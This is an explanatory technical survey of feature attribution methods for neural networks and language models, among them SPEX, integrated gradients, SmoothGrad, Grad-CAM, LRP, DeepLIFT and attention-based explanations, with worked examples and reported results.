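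The meaning of a text often depends on combinations of words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEX* that methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". But the positive meaning comes from the pair, and masking "never" alone turns the sentiment negative. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because a passage of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five.

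### Finding interactions in long prompts

SPEX avoids the search by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few features. It writes the model's output as a sum of numbers called Fourier coefficients, one for every subset of features. Each coefficient is added or subtracted depending on whether the mask hides an even or odd number of the features in its subset.

SPEX chooses its masks so that these coefficients fall into a limited number of bins, and measures the total in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient. Shifting the masks changes the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that identifies its subset. The small coefficients in the same bin disturb the pattern, so SPEX bases the shifts on an error-correcting code, a technique from digital communications for recovering garbled messages.

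Kang and colleagues tested how well the resulting formula predicts the output for 10,000 new random masks per input. They measured this by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average output. The table gives some of their results. They used DistilBERT, a small text classifier, for the film reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for the question-answering tasks.

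| Task | Number of features | Model calls per input | SPEX | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 28,000–31,000 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | About 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| Questions about several articles | 8–15 sentences | 16,000–22,000 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
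| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

KernelSHAP's scores could be negative even if it computed the Shapley values correctly. For the bicycle that needs three parts, the exact Shapley values predict ⅔ of a bicycle from two parts, when the true output is zero. Over all eight masks, their R² is −0.90. Shapley values divide up the difference between the baseline and the full input, whereas this test measures predictions on inputs with about half the features hidden. The comparison with LIME is more informative, and SPEX's advantage over LIME ranges from large to slight.

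Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley heads away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. The small Llama model also usually failed, and SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, a harmless remark about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. The deletion is a useful check because it measures the model's answers directly, but it covers only one puzzle.

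Tens of thousands of calls per explanation is far more than the 32 that ContextCite uses to score single sentences. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, get equally accurate explanations with about a tenth as many calls. They noticed that when a group of features has a large interaction, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Boosted decision trees, which build up combinations one split at a time, learn this kind of pattern well from limited data. ProxySPEX runs the language model on random masks, trains the trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

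Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with between 2 and 8 times n·log2(n) masks, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. On average, it predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso fit to single features, and it kept improving with more masks after the lasso had levelled off. To check whether large interactions tend to have important subgroups, they examined 20 inputs from each of two tasks. When they removed one feature from a large interaction, the remaining group was also among the largest more than 80% of the time. But the models in those two tasks were DistilBERT and CLIP, which matches images with text, so this is weak evidence about large generative models. They also found in simulations that the trees do poorly when a few large interactions have no important subgroups.

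Another weakness of reading interactions off a substitute model is that any mistake the substitute makes goes into the explanation. *ProxySHAP*, the method of Thies and colleagues, can correct for this. It computes the interactions of the trees exactly, estimates the interactions in the part of the output that the trees fail to predict, and adds the two. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, it had lower error than ProxySPEX and a regression-based competitor, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models for tables were boosted trees, which may have favoured a method built on trees, but ProxySHAP also had lower error on other kinds of model.

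The correction can also make the explanation less accurate, because the noise in its estimates grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the interactions. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. In their test on CLIP, with about 60 to 72 image patches and words per input, the correction made the computation take about ten times as long without improving the result. For long prompts, then, the accuracy of the explanation still depends mostly on how well the trees approximate the model.

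SPEX also depends on only a few interactions being large. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) summarises theoretical conditions for this. The model must not rely on interactions among very many features, and its average output must not fall too sharply as more features are hidden. The paper found a few strong interactions and many negligible ones in models that included Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions closely reproduce a language model's outputs over all possible masks, but checking every mask is feasible only for a small number of features. With ten features, 3% of the possible interactions is about 30. With 100 features, it is more than 10^28, so SPEX and ProxySPEX can work only if the fraction shrinks enormously as prompts get longer. ProxySPEX needed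 only about 200 coefficients for its film reviews and image captions, which is encouraging, but 200 coefficients are still much harder for a person to read than a ranked list of words.

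## How do gradients and integrated gradients assign credit?

Occlusion, LIME and most forms of SHAP need a few dozen to tens of thousands of model runs per explanation. Gradient-based methods for neural networks start from the slope of the model's output with respect to each input number. A single backward pass computes all of these slopes, even for a colour photograph with 150,000 input numbers.

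### Sensitivity and contribution

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) treats the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the image like the weights of a linear classifier, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Its saliency map takes the gradient's absolute values and gives each pixel the largest one among its three colour channels. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the logit most.

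They expected these pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition challenge. The network had learned only from image labels, not object locations. Its error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which did have location information. This is decent evidence that the bright pixels tend to fall on the object, although a separate colour-based procedure filled in the object's outline.

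A gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra euro adds €1.05 to the predicted capital if it goes into the first investment and €10 if it goes into the second. But if the person puts €100,000 in the first and €1,000 in the second, the first contributes €105,000 and the second only €10,000.

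The *gradient × input* method calculates these contributions by multiplying each slope by the feature's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model. For images, the multiplication also makes the maps look sharper, but *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that some of this sharpness may come from the picture itself. It also notes that if black is encoded as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

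In the bicycle example, min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), slightly increasing x1 (the frame) raises the output at a rate of 1, while increasing x2 (the wheels) has no effect. The gradient is therefore (1, 0), and so is gradient × input. Unlike the on/off masks of LIME and SHAP, the gradient reflects the surplus of wheels.

### When the slope is zero

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature function to show how gradients fail:

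f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

ReLU(z), the larger of z and 0, is a standard building block of neural networks. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0, but the gradient is 0, a problem called *saturation*. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) describes gradient × input as a way to reduce the problem, but it can't help here because 2 × 0 is 0.

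Occlusion gets this example right, since resetting x to 0 lowers the output by 1. But occlusion and gradients both fail when either of two features is enough to produce the output, like "awful" and "terrible" in the review. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, a small network's output stops rising once its two inputs sum to 1. At (1, 1), both methods give each input a score of zero.

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found that saturation was common in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They gradually brightened thirty random photographs from black and tracked the network's output. The probability of the top class levelled off for every photograph, and for most of them at about 20% of full brightness. The logits and the activity in the intermediate layers levelled off too, so explaining the logit instead of the probability doesn't avoid the problem.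 Sundararajan et al. suggest that the slopes of important features flatten only after the network has learned those features well, which would make saturation a side effect of good training.

One of their photographs shows a camera, which the network labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.994. The gradient map mostly highlighted pixels to the left of the camera and above it. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.997, so the network could identify the camera without them.

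### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients solve this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, including the part where the output is still rising. The point a fraction α of the way along the line is x′ + α(x − x′), so if the baseline is black and the input is a photograph, the image gradually brightens from black to the full photograph.

As α increases, each feature changes at the constant rate xi − x′i. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

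Σ (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi,

with the slopes taken at the current point on the path. Adding up this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, f(x) − f(x′). The total is a sum with one term per feature, and those terms are the attributions:

IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

Each score is the feature's change from the baseline multiplied by the output's average slope with respect to that feature along the path. The method satisfies completeness without a separate correction because it splits the total change in output among the features. The kinks in a ReLU network normally don't matter because the path crosses each one at a single point.

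In the saturated example, x goes from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. In the network with two saturating inputs, both slopes are also 1 for half of the path, and each input has an attribution of ½.

For the bicycle, the path runs through the points (α, 3α). Every point after the start has fewer frames than wheels, so the slopes there are (1, 0). The frames score 1 × 1 = 1 and the wheels score 3 × 0 = 0, so the frames get all the credit.

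Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion also multiplies a feature's change by an average slope, but it moves one feature at a time while the others stay at their full values. When the frames go from 0 to 1 with three pairs of wheels in stock, the slope is always 1, so the frames score 1. When the pairs of wheels go from 0 to 3 with one frame in stock, the slope is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 afterwards, so the wheels score 3 × ⅓ = 1. Occlusion counts the bicycle twice because it takes a separate path for each feature, whereas integrated gradients follow one path for both.

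### How many steps are enough?

Software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points:

IGi ≈ (xi − x′i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f/∂xi, taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m.

Each point requires one gradient call, however many features there are. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. By comparison, a Shapley calculation that adds the pixels of a 100 × 100 image one at a time takes 10,000 model runs for a single ordering.

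Completeness lets the user check whether the number of steps, m, is large enough. The user runs the model on the input and the baseline, then compares the difference between the two outputs with the sum of the attributions. If they don't match closely, m should be larger. In the saturated example, five steps place the points at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Only two of them lie on the slope, so the attribution is 2 × ⅖ = 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps it is 0.96.

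Individual scores can be wrong even when the attributions pass the check, because an error of +0.1 in one feature can cancel an error of −0.1 in another. The check also doesn't test whether the baseline was sensible, since the attributions add up for any baseline.

Because the scores are in the units of the output, one can report them as shares of the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues studied a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, they attributed 46% of the prediction to pairs of bonded atoms and −3% to all other pairs. When they applied integrated gradients to a related network, several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. This exposed a fault in the network's design, which didn't fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs.

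### Why are the maps noisy?

Gradient maps of photographs are typically full of scattered bright specks. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations: the network may really rely on scattered pixels, or its gradients may fluctuate so sharply that their values at one exact input mean little. To test for such fluctuations, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a slightly altered copy that looked the same to the human eye. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient values for a single pixel changed greatly.

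The bicycle example has the same problem on a small scale. The gradient is (1, 0) at (1, 1.1) and (0, 1) at (1.1, 1), although the two inputs are almost the same. A ReLU network is made of a huge number of linear pieces, and the gradient can jump at every border between them.

*SmoothGrad* averages the gradients at many copies of the input, each with different random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. In the bicycle example, with a standard deviation of 0.5, SmoothGrad gives about (0.56, 0.44) at (1, 1.1) and (0.44, 0.56) at (1.1, 1), so the sudden switch disappears.

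The average of the gradients around a point equals the gradient of the average output around it, so SmoothGrad's map explains a blurred version of the model rather than the original. This doesn't fix saturation unless the noise moves some copies of the input into the range where the output is still rising. At x = 2 in the saturated example, only about 2% of the noisy copies fall below 1, so SmoothGrad gives 0.02.

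| Method | Saturated example, x = 2 | Bicycle at (1, 3) | Bicycle at (1, 1.1) | Gradient calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.5 | 0.02 | (0.998, 0.002) | (0.56, 0.44) | About 50 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 20–300 |

Integrated gradients don't remove the sudden switch either, because at (1.1, 1) they assign all the credit to the wheels. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identifies a common class of functions for which a small change in the input can change the attributions disproportionately. Averaging over noisy copies works for integrated gradients too, but it takes 50 times as much computation.

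The evidence that SmoothGrad improves gradient maps is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients, but they had no correct answer to compare them with. A map that neatly highlights the object could still be wrong if the network relies on the background. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses the same averaging but leaves open whether the noise comes from the model or the attribution method.

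A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, so a gradient map can look almost entirely black unless it is drawn with a cap on those values. Smilkov and colleagues set the cap at the 99th percentile.

### Taking another path

The straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it as the simplest and also by an argument from axioms, but any path that moves each feature steadily towards its final value gives scores that add up. The paths can disagree completely about who gets the credit:

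| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 3) | Frames | Wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0 |
| All the wheels, then the frame | 1 | 0 |
| The frame, then all the wheels | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two one-at-a-time paths | ½ | ½ |

The last row is the Shapley value, because each one-at-a-time path is one order of joining. Integrated gradients move all the features together.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) traces some of the noise to the straight-line path. In one of its photographs, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, but the slopes for individual pixels were still large. Their positive and negative contributions cancelled in the total, so the completeness check couldn't reveal them, but they remained in the map as specks.

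Guided IG uses the model to choose its path. At each step, it finds the 10% of unfinished pixels with the flattest slopes and moves only those towards their final values. The pixels with the steepest slopes move last, when most of the picture is already in place. In the bicycle example, the wheels and frames have equal slopes at the baseline, so the first step determines which gets the credit. If the wheels move first, their slope stays at zero and the frames get all the credit for the bicycle, and vice versa.

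Each step of Guided IG depends on the previous gradient, so the steps for one image can't run in parallel. The path can also stray into images unlike those the network was trained on. Kapishnikov and colleagues limit this by forcing the path back to the straight line at chosen points. They report that Guided IG beat related methods in nearly every experiment. However, its maps are cleaner partly because it is designed to approximately minimise the total size of the contributions along the path, both positive and negative. That would remove specks whether or not they reflected something the network does.

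*Blur IG*, from *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020), follows a path from a heavily blurred copy of the picture to the sharp original. The intermediate pictures are blurred instead of dark, and fine detail appears last. A black pixel can receive a score as long as blurring changes its colour. The initial blur must leave nothing recognisable, because the scores only account for changes from that point on.

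### Paths between words

Language models turn each token, which is a word or part of one, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients can move these numbers from a baseline embedding to the real one and add up their scores for each token. Unlike a photograph at half brightness, which is still a picture, the points on the way don't correspond to any text.

*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tested how models treat such points by asking them to repeat a "word" that lay between two embeddings. For a point between apples and bananas, the only likely answers were tokens related to those two fruits. Models classed a point between cats and dogs as an animal, and their answer to whether it meows depended on how close the point was to cats. So models can respond to mixtures in an orderly way, but gradients at these points describe the response to an input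 that no prompt could contain.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) argues that this makes integrated gradients perform poorly on large language models. On a path from an all-zero baseline, words such as "and" often had the highest scores at intermediate points even though they had little to do with the prediction. The comparison used a variant that measures the length of a vector instead of a signed contribution, and its test of the scores was whether the words seemed relevant. It is therefore better evidence that the scores at intermediate points are unreliable than of how wrong the final scores are.

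Several variants are designed to keep the path closer to real text. *Discretized IG* replaces the straight line with a path through points near actual words. According to *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), this method preserves completeness but needs a lot of computation to search for suitable words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) places evenly spaced points on the straight line, finds the nearest words in the vocabulary, and builds the path from those words.

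*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) describes *Sequential IG*, which moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. This avoids sentences made entirely of mixtures. But by completeness, the scores for a word's embedding add up to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word at its baseline. This difference is the word's occlusion score, so before any rescaling, Sequential IG also gives zero to both "awful" and "terrible".

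Another option is to use the embedding of the mask token as the baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this with a language model trained to fill in masked tokens. Ordinary language models, which predict the next token, have no equivalent. The path then starts from an input the model saw in training, but the points along it mix the mask and word embeddings, and training doesn't normally include such mixtures.

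### The same calculation inside a network

Researchers also apply this calculation to a language model's internal components, to find out which ones produce a behaviour. *Activation patching* runs the model on a prompt, replaces one component's output with its output on an altered prompt, and records how the target changes. This takes a separate run for every component or connection, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) counts around 10,000 connections in GPT-2 Small. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together by multiplying the difference between a component's two outputs by the gradient of the target with respect to that output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says this takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The method is gradient × input with the altered prompt as the baseline and the sign reversed, so it also fails under saturation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*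 (2026) calls the estimate unreliable wherever the gradient on the original prompt is close to zero, because the score is then small no matter how much the component matters. The integrated version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over points between the two prompts, while *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

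## How do Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT trace a prediction back through the layers?

Integrated gradients treat a network as a single function and use only its slopes with respect to the input. Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT also use the values the network computes between input and output. All three work backwards from the target. LRP and DeepLIFT continue to the input, while Grad-CAM stops at an intermediate layer.

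### Feature maps and class activation mapping

In a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, each layer slides a set of small filters over the image or over the previous layer's output. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a *feature map*, in which a high number means the filter's pattern is present at that position. The maps in the last layers are coarse, but they still follow the layout of the image, so the top left cell corresponds to the top left of the image.

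*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which uses these maps to explain predictions. CAM requires a network that averages each final feature map into one number and computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of these averages. To explain a class's logit, CAM multiplies each map by its weight for that class and adds the results cell by cell. The average of the resulting grid's cells equals the logit, apart from any constant term, so each cell shows how much its location contributed.

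Many networks of the time had several more layers between the feature maps and the logits. Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

### Grad-CAM, step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by replacing CAM's weights with gradients.

1. Run the network and choose a target, usually a class logit, and a convolutional layer, usually the last.
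2. Compute the slope of the target with respect to every cell of every feature map in that layer.
3. Average the slopes within each map. The average is the map's weight, αk.
4. Multiply each map Ak by its weight and add the maps cell by cell.
5. Set negative values to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and draw it as a heat map.

Steps 4 and 5 compute ReLU(Σ αk·Ak). Suppose two 2 × 2 feature maps, written row by row, are [[1, 0], [0, 2]] and [[0, 3], [0, 0]], with weights of 0.5 and −1. Their weighted sum is [[0.5, −3], [0, 1]]. Setting the negative value to zero gives [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]], so the heat map is brightest at the bottom right.

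Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, whereas occlusion needs hundreds of runs. It can also explain a word in a caption or the answer to a question about an image. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model for the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

### What the heat map leaves out

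The maps have low resolution. In two standard networks the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to 16 × 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. *Guided Grad-CAM* adds detail, such as a tiger cat's stripes, by multiplying the enlarged map by a pixel-level map from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU. But Selvaraju and colleagues note that guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for every class, so the fine detail carries little information about the class. Guided Grad-CAM also produces convincing pictures for networks with random parameters.

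Step 5 removes negative evidence. The −3 at the top right had the largest magnitude in the example, but in the final map that cell looks the same as the bottom left, which had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest making a second map with the signs of the gradients reversed. Here it would be [[0, 3], [0, 0]], which shows only the evidence against the class.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, give a hypothetical example of how this can mislead someone who reads only the highlighted parts. A hospital note contains the phrase "denies chest pain", and the patient has a 55% chance of readmission. An explanation of "readmission" that leaves out "denies" could make the chance look like 80%. LIME and SHAP have the same problem when a reader sees only the features with the highest scores for one class.

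Averaging the slopes in step 3 discards which cell each slope belongs to. The weight of 0.5 in the example could come from the slopes [[4, 0], [0, −2]]. Increasing the bottom right cell of the first map would then lower the logit, but Grad-CAM would still make that cell the brightest. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) introduced *HiResCAM*, which multiplies each cell by its own slope. If the slopes for the second map are all −1, the sum is [[4, −3], [0, −4]], and removing the negative values leaves only the top left cell.

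If a single fully connected layer follows the feature maps, the logit is a linear function of their cells, and HiResCAM's products are exactly the cells' contributions. In networks that average each map before this layer, such as ResNet, every cell in a map has the same slope, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heatmap. With several fully connected layers, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM is guaranteed to give the cells' exact contributions. Even exact contributions are for cells of the last feature maps, not pixels. Each cell can depend on a large area of the photograph, so the patch under a bright cell isn't necessarily what mattered.

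On chest scans, Draelos and Carin found cases where Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. When they showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps of everyday photographs, the workers judged Grad-CAM's maps to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. This made Grad-CAM's maps more convincing, even though the method is less exact.

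### How well did the maps locate objects?

The early evidence for Grad-CAM came mostly from object localisation. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest bright region in the heatmap for each ImageNet photo, then compared that box with boxes drawn by people. The table gives the error rates for each network's top prediction.

| Method | Network | Localisation error | Classification error |
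|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | VGG-16 | 61.1% | 30.4% |
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 56.5% | 30.4% |
| CAM | VGG-16, altered and retrained | 57.2% | 33.4% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Even at the time, networks trained on bounding boxes did much better. In a test by Zhou and colleagues that allowed five guesses, CAM had an error of 37.1%, compared with 26.7% for a network of the same family trained on boxes.

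Localisation is also the wrong test for an explanation, as Draelos and Carin argue. If a model recognises boats by the water, a faithful map highlights the water and scores poorly. Selvaraju and colleagues ran a more relevant check, comparing their maps with occlusion scores on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation but still weak.

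The Grad-CAM paper's classifier for doctors and nurses is a more persuasive case. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested it was using gender. The training pictures came from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. As with LIME's newsgroup classifier, the evidence that the maps were right came from outside them, in this case from the training data and the gain in accuracy.

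### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP gives every unit in the network a score called *relevance*. It starts by setting the output's relevance equal to the target. It then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, following a *conservation rule* that keeps the total the same from layer to layer.

There are several ways to divide the relevance. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, give the ε rule, which works well for text, and note that other rules suit convolutional layers better. If a unit computes zj = Σ xi·wij + bj and has relevance Rj, its input i receives

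Ri = xi·wij / (zj + ε·sign(zj)) · Rj,

and an input that feeds several units adds up what it receives from each. The small constant ε prevents division by numbers close to zero. A nonlinearity such as ReLU passes its relevance back unchanged.

For example, the bicycle function min(x1, x2) can be written as the network x2 − max(0, x2 − x1). At the input (1, 3), the output is 3 − 2 = 1. Ignoring ε, the output's relevance of 1 divides into 3 for the wheels (x2) and −2 for the max unit. The max unit's input is x2 − x1 = 3 − 1 = 2, so the wheels receive 3/2 of the unit's relevance of −2, or −3, and the frames (x1) receive −1/2 of it, or +1. In total, the wheels score 3 − 3 = 0 and the frames score 1.

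This gives the same answer as gradient × input for ReLU networks without constant terms (biases), according to Sarpong and Commey. The two match because each unit's relevance equals its output times the slope of the target with respect to that output. Dividing by zj cancels the output and leaves xi times the slope that the chain rule gives. For nonlinearities other than ReLU, LRP replaces the slope with the ratio of the unit's output to its input, so the results differ.

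Biases also receive some of the relevance. Arras and colleagues note that the input scores add up to the logit only if all biases are zero, and suggest setting the biases to zero to check that an implementation is correct.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network on a baseline and on the input, and compares each unit's values in the two runs. It then divides the change in the output among the changes in the units below. Under its *Rescale* rule, a nonlinearity passes back its change in output divided by its change in input.

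This solves the saturated example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). When x goes from 0 to 2, the input of the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is ½. The two minus signs in f cancel, so the score for x is 2 × ½ = 1.

The ratio is the average slope of one unit between the baseline and the input, whereas integrated gradients average the slope of the whole network. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods converge when the changes in the input are small. They can differ for larger changes because DeepLIFT multiplies averages from separate layers. The last column of the table shows the scores for an example function, ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) + x2 − 1), which rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (2, 1).

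| Method | Saturated example, x = 2 | Bicycle at (1, 3) | Two-layer example at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| LRP, ε rule | 0 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1 | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | (1, 0) | (⅔, ⅓) |

In the two-layer example, the output is 1. LRP assigns 3 units of relevance to the inputs and a total of −2 to the two constants of −1. In the saturated example, it assigns all the relevance to the constant 1.

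DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, far fewer than integrated gradients. Its scores, like DeepSHAP's, can depend on how the network is built. DeepSHAP requires more computation than DeepLIFT, but Gevaert and colleagues found that it did not always perform better in tests on eight image datasets.

### Are attention weights an explanation?

Language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, which process a sequence of tokens. In a vision transformer, the tokens are patches of the image. For each token, an attention layer computes a set of weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average numbers called values from the tokens that token can draw on. These weights are a convenient candidate for attributions because the model already computes them for every prediction, and they carry real information. For example, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) mention in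 *AttnLRP* that attention maps can divide an image into its objects.

But they consider the weights inadequate as explanations because the weights are the same whichever class one wants to explain and don't reflect the rest of the network, including the feed-forward layers, where language models store much of their factual knowledge. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution within the attention layer either. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0 contributes 0, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5. Because the weights are never negative, they also can't show that a token counted against the answer.

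Some methods try to fix this by multiplying the raw attention weights by their gradient or by the size of the values, and *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) compares these versions with the raw weights. *Attention rollout* combines the weights of successive layers, but the result still isn't specific to a class. Achtibat and colleagues also found checkerboard patterns in its maps for vision transformers.

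Grad-CAM also needs adapting, because vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps at these layers. Achtibat and colleagues describe a version by Chefer and colleagues that weights the last attention map by the gradient of the class. The resulting map is specific to the class but no finer than the image patches. A later variant uses only positive contributions, so, like the original, it does not show evidence against the class.

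### Relevance rules for transformers

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) was an early use of LRP on transformers. It scored attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, but did not trace relevance all the way back to the input. Going further is difficult because an attention layer multiplies two computed quantities, the weights and the values, and produces the weights with a softmax. The ordinary LRP rules don't handle the multiplication or the softmax well.

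One solution is to treat the attention weights as constants, so that all the relevance goes to the values. If a weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5 and the product has a relevance of 4, the value receives all 4. The explanation then shows what information the layer passed on, but not why it attended to a particular token.

*AttnLRP* divides the relevance equally, giving 2 to the weight and 2 to the value. This matches the Shapley values for a product with a baseline of zero, since the product is zero if either factor is zero. The weight's share then passes back through the softmax to the numbers that determined the weight. For this step, AttnLRP uses gradient × input, which doesn't conserve relevance. Arras and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a softmax produces non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias.

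Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on Llama 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and that SmoothGrad and integrated gradients failed to remove the noise from gradients in large transformers. Because they developed AttnLRP and have an interest in the comparison, results from other applications are useful. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) ranked genes by relevance in one set of cells and masked them in another. On a scale where higher is more faithful, LRP with AttnLRP's rules scored 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140 on three models, while attention rollout scored 0.017, −0.002 and 0.885. This is strong evidence against rollout on these models, but much weaker evidence that AttnLRP's particular rules are the best.

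AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass. According to the documentation for LXT, its software library, computation stays constant as the number of layers grows, and memory grows with the square root of that number. "Constant" presumably refers to the number of passes, since a single pass takes longer in a deeper network. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements the method as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, so standard software can do most of the computation. Because the method needs so little computation, it is also practical to use relevance while a model is running, as *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) does.

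Later work has extended the rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that explanations of transformers must also account for token positions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the individual operations that the software records during a run, so researchers don't have to write new rules for each architecture.

Which rules LRP should use remains unsettled. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where LRP disagrees with the effect of removing part of the input. These disagreements don't by themselves show that LRP is wrong, because removing one part at a time misses redundant evidence, such as "awful" and "terrible" in the same text.

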